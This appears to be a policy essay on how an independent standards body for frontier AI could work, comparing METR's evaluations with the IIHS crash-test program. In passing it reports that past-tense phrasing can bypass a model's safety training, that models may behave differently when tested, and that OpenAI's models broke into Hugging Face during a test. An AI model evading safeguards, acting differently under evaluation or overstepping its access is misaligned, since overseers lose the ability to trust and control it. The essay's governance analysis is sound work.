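SE Gyges, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks METR doesn't deserve much trust. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that METR discloses strong social ties between its staff and AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

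These criticisms are fair, but METR's published work doesn't read like that of a captured evaluator. In May METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. After weeks inside the company, METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they also thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Still, a few months of good behavior can't show what the relationship will be like after several years.

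### Who leaves, and for where

An institute can depend less on companies by hiring people who know as much as the companies' staff, but it can't match what the companies pay. UK AISI has advertised senior technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year, which is very high for the British civil service. Anthropic has advertised research engineering jobs at more than $300,000 plus equity.

Government institutes have still recruited well, often from the companies. UK AISI hired Jade Leung from OpenAI and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. People who take a large pay cut to test models probably care about the work, and they know where a developer might hide a weakness. They also have former colleagues, and sometimes shares, at the companies they test. An institute can require them to sell their shares, but it can't do much about their friendships with former colleagues.

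People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic within weeks. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, ran a research nonprofit, and joined the American institute in 2024. By September 2026 he sat on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, although he gives the pay to charity. The concern is more about the people still at the institutes, who can see that a reputation for being friendly to the companies might lead to work with them later. None of these moves shows that Kelly, Christiano or Sunak did the companies a favor while in government.

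Cooling-off rules are the usual remedy. Under American law, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. The aviation rule is narrower, letting a former FAA inspector or certification official join a manufacturer they oversaw but not represent it before the FAA for two years. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions between AI companies and auditors. Charnock and colleagues discuss a ban on evaluators joining a developer's competitors, which would protect the developer's secrets, but a ban on joining the developer itself would do more for independence.

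A waiting period also makes recruiting harder. A researcher who spends a year away from frontier models in 2027 may come back badly out of date, and an institute that pays less than half what a company does would already be asking staff to give up a lot. The institute could pay people during the wait, which would cost little compared with losing them or having them go easy on a future employer. It could also limit the rule to staff who judged a particular company's work.

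### Access by right

Supporters of embedded evaluation can argue that keeping staff away from AI companies does less to protect a standards body from capture than giving evaluators a right to be there and to publish what they find. Nuclear power offers some support for this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at American nuclear plants, and federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees. The plant's owner must provide an office and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Because the owner can't remove the inspectors, they can be friendly with the engineers they meet every day. The commission publishes the inspectors' reports and moves each inspector to another plant after at most seven years.

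The FAA's experience and the acid damage that nuclear inspectors missed at Davis-Besse show that legal access isn't enough. The same may be true of AI regulation in the European Union. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine companies that refuse. But it still relies on paid technical help from METR, a small nonprofit, to assess whether people could lose control of AI, and METR needs the companies' cooperation for much of its other work.

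Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would correct many of the weaknesses in METR's early arrangements. Evaluators would work inside the company continuously, see what employees doing similar work can see, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A company that refused a request would have to explain why. It could redact sensitive information but not a finding that was merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. They also mention clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. These would reassure nervous developers but undo much of the benefit, because the companies with the worst findings would have the most reason to withdraw.

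The paper also points out that voluntary assessments expose companies that take part to bad publicity and lawsuits while protecting those that refuse. That is a good argument for making access compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators with developers will encourage them to focus on what the developers want to know, which is also more likely when developers host them voluntarily.

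Some tests don't require a close relationship with the AI company. In August 2026 the nonprofit AVERI and Google published a method for testing a Gemini model, using encryption and hardware checks to keep the questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, and the method still requires some trust in Google. A standards body could use this method to test a model, but not to find a flaw like the one in Anthropic's monitoring.

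A standards body also needs evidence it can show to others. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for evaluators simply to certify that a company is safe. Cotra wants the underlying evidence made public so that standards don't rest on private judgment. The redactions in November show that the companies are far from doing this. Until they publish more, a standards body could at least insist that its own staff see the full evidence and that someone outside the company decide which parts must stay secret.

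## Whether any body can set best-in-class standards rather than minimum ones

A standards body could have secure funding, protection from politicians and full access to every model, and still publish a standard that most developers already meet. Committees that need agreement strongly tend to do this.

Suppose ten companies sit on a committee, one at each level of safety practice from 1 (laxest) to 10 (strictest). Each company votes for any standard it already meets and against any that would cost it money. If a standard needs seven votes, the strictest one that can pass is level 4, because the companies at levels 4 to 10 already meet it. If everyone has to agree, only level 1 can pass. ISO's voting rules give a similar result when countries vote to protect their own companies.

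Real committees can do better than this because academics and governments also take part, and because a company may accept some cost if a rival's accident would also hurt it. Committees can be quite ambitious about compatibility. A phone maker will redesign its phones for a faster Wi-Fi standard so that they work with everyone else's equipment, but a company that lags on safety gets no similar benefit from meeting a stricter safety standard.

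An independent author could ignore the votes and adopt company 10's practice, but the other nine would suspect the author of favoring company 10. Staying neutral becomes harder as a standard demands more. For example, one AI developer might screen every request with separate software while another trains its model to refuse. A standard that required screening software would give the first company an advantage even if the second company's method worked just as well.

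One solution is to specify the result and let each company decide how to achieve it. This works only if someone can measure the result, as American insurers have done for car crashes.

### A crash test that most cars failed

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a nonprofit funded by American car insurers. Since 1995 it has crash-tested new cars and rated them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It has no legal power over carmakers.

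By 2012 almost every new car earned a good rating in IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But people were still dying in cars with good ratings. IIHS studied those crashes and found that in about a quarter of the serious ones, only the front corner of the car had struck something (*Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, 2023). A corner impact often misses the strong rails of the frame, so the structure around the driver has to withstand most of the force.

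IIHS therefore added a "small overlap" test, which drives a quarter of the car's front into a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Claims Journal (2012) reported that two of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury models, earned a good rating, one was acceptable, four were marginal and four were poor, including the Mercedes C-Class and the Audi A4. About 10% of all the vehicles IIHS tested early in the program earned a good rating and 40% a poor one, which made the test a best-in-class standard.

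The test also favored a company that was already ahead. Volvo, which made one of the two cars rated good, had run similar tests since the late 1980s, according to Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings* (2012). But IIHS had chosen the test because of how people were dying in crashes, and rivals could check this against crash records. IIHS also scored results, such as how far the car's structure pushed into the driver's space and what happened to the dummy, and left the design to the manufacturers.

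*Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) found that 13 carmakers had redesigned models for the IIHS small overlap test by 2014. All of them reinforced the space around the occupants, and some also added structures that made the car slide off the barrier. In the eight models that IIHS tested before and after a redesign, the structure pushed in 6 to 45 centimeters less afterward. But the risk of injury rose in three of them because the seat belts and airbags no longer suited the way the car moved.

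Some companies had strengthened only the driver's side, which was the only side IIHS tested. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that David Zuby of IIHS called this unsurprising and didn't criticize the companies for it. IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017, and nearly every car it tests now earns a good rating on both sides. The Jeep Wrangler has been an exception, but a frame change in October 2025 raised its rating to acceptable, AutoInformed reported.

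### How many lives it saved

*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of cars with a good small-overlap rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. Federal records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the study counted all frontal crashes, and the benefit is probably larger in the crashes that the test imitates. But the study didn't control for seat belt use, and IIHS later found that people in lower-rated cars wear seat belts less often.

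Cars rated acceptable cut the risk by 11%, almost as much as cars rated good. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from getting cars out of the bottom grades, which a strict enough minimum standard might also have done.

IIHS's largest claim is that its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), who all work for IIHS, credit about 3,800 of these to the two small-overlap tests and most of the rest to the older front and side tests in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*. They assume that without each test, the share of cars good enough to pass would never have risen. This favors IIHS, since carmakers would surely have made some improvements anyway. They also value the benefits at about 900 times the $600 million that insurers contributed, but this leaves out what carmakers and buyers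 paid for stronger cars. Even if the true number of lives saved is a tenth as large, it is a remarkable result for an organization that can't force carmakers to meet its standards.

IIHS keeps raising its requirements. It dropped its roof test in 2022 because nearly every car passed, and its newer side test hits the car with 82% more energy than the original, according to IIHS (2025). When it added a back-seat dummy to the older frontal test, it warned carmakers that it would change the scoring after a year. IIHS (2024) says it was still checking its formula for chest injuries, but was already sure that better rear seat belts would save lives and didn't want to wait. An AI standards body could also publish provisional scores and set a date for revising them.

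### The government's rules and stars

The US government has set minimum safety rules for cars since 1968, and in the late 1970s it began publishing results from crash tests that go beyond those rules. Buyers now see the results as ratings of one to five stars, but the ratings have largely stopped distinguishing between cars. In 2019, 98% of the vehicles tested got four or five stars for crash protection, according to FairWarning's *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* (2019).

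The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the program, has found it hard to make the ratings tougher. GAO's *Driver Assistance Technologies* (2024) found that in March 2024 its planned updates were still unfinished after more than a decade. That December NHTSA added four technologies, including pedestrian braking and blind-spot warnings, which earn a car a checkmark if they pass its tests. It has yet to develop a system for rating how well they work. In September 2025 it delayed the additions by a year at the carmakers' request. Shepardson (2025) reports that their trade group had complained that very few vehicles would qualify for the top rating, but few vehicles should qualify for a best-in-class rating at first. The group also complained, fairly, that NHTSA had not published its procedures for the pedestrian tests.

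But the minimum rules have probably saved many more lives than the ratings. Schumacher and colleagues cite NHTSA's estimate that half a century of safety improvements saved 40,348 lives in 2019. Seat belts accounted for about half, and NHTSA attributed most of the total to its mandatory standards. A minimum rule applies to every new car, including those whose buyers never look at a rating.

Minimum rules can also rise toward the standards set by ratings. In 2010 the government adopted IIHS's requirements for the size and position of head restraints. It also raised its roof-strength requirement. One IIHS document describes the new requirement as similar to that for a good rating, although another places it in the marginal range.

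Government can set best-in-class standards when a law gives it a formula. Under the US Clean Air Act, the limit on toxic emissions from existing factories must be at least as strict as the average of the cleanest 12% in their industry. Officials can rank factories by measured emissions instead of deciding whose technology they prefer. In an industry with fewer than 30 factories, the law uses the average of the five cleanest. Frontier AI has only about five developers, so that formula would average the whole industry.

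### Would a crash-test institute work for AI?

IIHS can measure the deaths and injuries it tries to prevent. Crash records show which collisions kill people, crash-test dummies show roughly how badly a person would be hurt, and later deaths show whether the ratings were right. AI developers have had embarrassing incidents but, fortunately, no catastrophe that a tester could use to check its predictions.

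IIHS can also buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer, though it sometimes checks the manufacturer's own test data instead. An AI tester can subscribe to a released model or download one with open weights, which may be enough to test how easily people can misuse it. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model or to a developer's internal monitoring.

METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 depended more on the developer than IIHS's ratings depend on carmakers. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

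Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) because they pay for crashes. They would have much less to gain from preventing an AI catastrophe, because their policy limits would cap what they had to pay.

Car buyers care about safety partly because they could be hurt in a crash. A company that buys an AI coding agent is unlikely to be the main victim if somebody else uses the same model to make a pathogen. A developer with a poor safety rating might therefore lose few customers, unless governments or other large buyers refused to do business with it.

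### How well AI tests predict harm

AI testers don't yet have a tool as reliable as the crash-test dummy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. In one medical study, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training.

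Tests also leave out much of what determines real harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most assessments examine one model in isolation, though agents increasingly work with other agents, and that few assessments involve a representative number of human users. Models may also behave differently when being tested.

Still, tests can support some claims, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that one can calculate which ones. If a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. About 300 clean tests are therefore enough to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but it takes about three million to say with the same confidence that it is below one in a million. If people had 100 million conversations a day with the model, a rate of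 one in a million would still mean 100 harmful conversations a day.

That calculation works only if the test questions resemble what people ask in practice. Carroll (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to make them more realistic by simulating ordinary use of a model before its release. The simulations predicted how often the model would misbehave after release better than tests built from deliberately difficult conversations. They remained informative when they started from public chat data, so outsiders could use the method without a developer's private logs. The method is promising for common misbehavior, but it would provide little information about a disaster that happens once in a billion conversations.

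Even measuring what models can do is getting harder. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Humans have to be timed on those tasks, and having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of expert work.

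The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative assumption. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take people, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model that METR measured at 20 hours might really be at 9 or 46. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who wanted to require extra safeguards above, say, 40 hours would have trouble defending that threshold.

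It would help if AI could write the tests, but so far it writes them badly. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This may change, since the best recent models do better than those of a year earlier.

### Ten doublings per standard

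IIHS could take its time because cars change slowly. Nine years after its first side test, about 90% of the vehicles it rated had earned a good rating. Taylor estimates that AI developers release new models about every six months. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow while people wrote different kinds of rules, if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Kind of rule | Time to write | Growth in the time horizon |
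|---|---|---|
| American agencies' guidance on AI incidents | About 3 months | 1.8 times |
| The EU's code of practice | About 10 months | 7 times |
| A typical ISO standard | About 3 years | 1,000 times |

The trend may not last three years, so the last figure is not a reliable forecast. But even if the trend were much slower, an ISO committee would still be writing about models that are no longer in use.

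A body could deal with this by splitting its standard into a main text and an annex. The main text would cover whatever should stay the same for years, such as definitions, what evaluators may see and who may withhold a report. The annex would contain the tests and numbers, which a small technical team would revise every few months. A consensus committee could write the main text but would be far too slow for the annex.

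### What a body could write today

Some areas of AI safety are much closer to car safety than others.

| Area | What a body could write now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | A best-in-class standard | Proof that any defense would stop the most capable states |
| Incident reporting | A best-in-class standard | A common scale of severity |
| Testing before release | A demanding procedure | A pass mark for rare, severe harms |
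| Safeguards against misuse | A procedure that produces a score | A defensible minimum score; any lasting safeguard for downloaded models |
| Alignment | Neither | A way to measure it |

A model's weights are files, and security engineers have protected valuable files for decades. In 2024, researchers at RAND sorted defenses for weights into five levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the best-equipped state agencies. A standards body could choose one of the higher levels and add requirements that an auditor can check. For example, it could limit data leaving the computers that hold the weights to one megabyte per second. A thief would then need 23 days to copy two terabytes of weights, and an auditor could test the limit by trying to send out a dummy file faster. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had adopted controls of this kind, so the requirement would favor a company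 that is already ahead, as the small-overlap test favored Volvo. The body could reduce that advantage by specifying how long a theft must take and letting companies choose how to slow it down.

Incident reporting requires very little new science. American agencies have already defined a control incident. California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The EU's code allows two days when an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A best-in-class standard could combine the strictest of these rules and also require public disclosure.

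The standard should also cover detection, because a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own. Taylor notes that OpenAI took another five days to trace the attack to one of its own tests. An auditor could stage a harmless break-in and time how long the developer takes to notice.

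A standards body could specify how evaluators should test models before release, but not what result is safe enough. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) covers two early attempts at written procedures, STREAM for reporting evaluations and AEF-1 for evaluators' independence. A more demanding procedure might require six weeks of access, include models that the company uses only internally, and bar the company from editing the findings. Most current tests would fall well short of that, so the procedure would be best-in-class. A pass mark is feasible for harms common enough to measure. For rare, severe harms, even a threshold that a company sets for itself can be hard to apply, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold showed.

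Safeguards against misuse fall somewhere in between, because testers can measure how long it takes to defeat them. UK AISI's December 2025 trends report compares two models released six months apart. Experts took about 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. Hours of expert effort could become a score, like centimeters of intrusion in a crash test. But the score depends on who is attacking and what tools they have, and one successful attacker can post the method online for everyone else. A body could standardize the attack team, its time limit and how fast the developer must repair what it finds, but it would struggle to say whether seven hours is enough. For open-weight models, this procedure wouldn't help much, since people can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

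Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Testers can count particular kinds of bad behavior, but nobody knows how to reliably infer from those counts what a model would do with more power or less supervision. In its summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5, METR explicitly doesn't try to say whether the model has particular alignment properties (METR (2026)). A standards body could require developers to publish their evidence, which would help researchers, but it has no procedure that would give people good reason to trust a model. In the meantime, it can set strict rules for containing models, because an auditor can check, for example, whether an agent can reach the internet.
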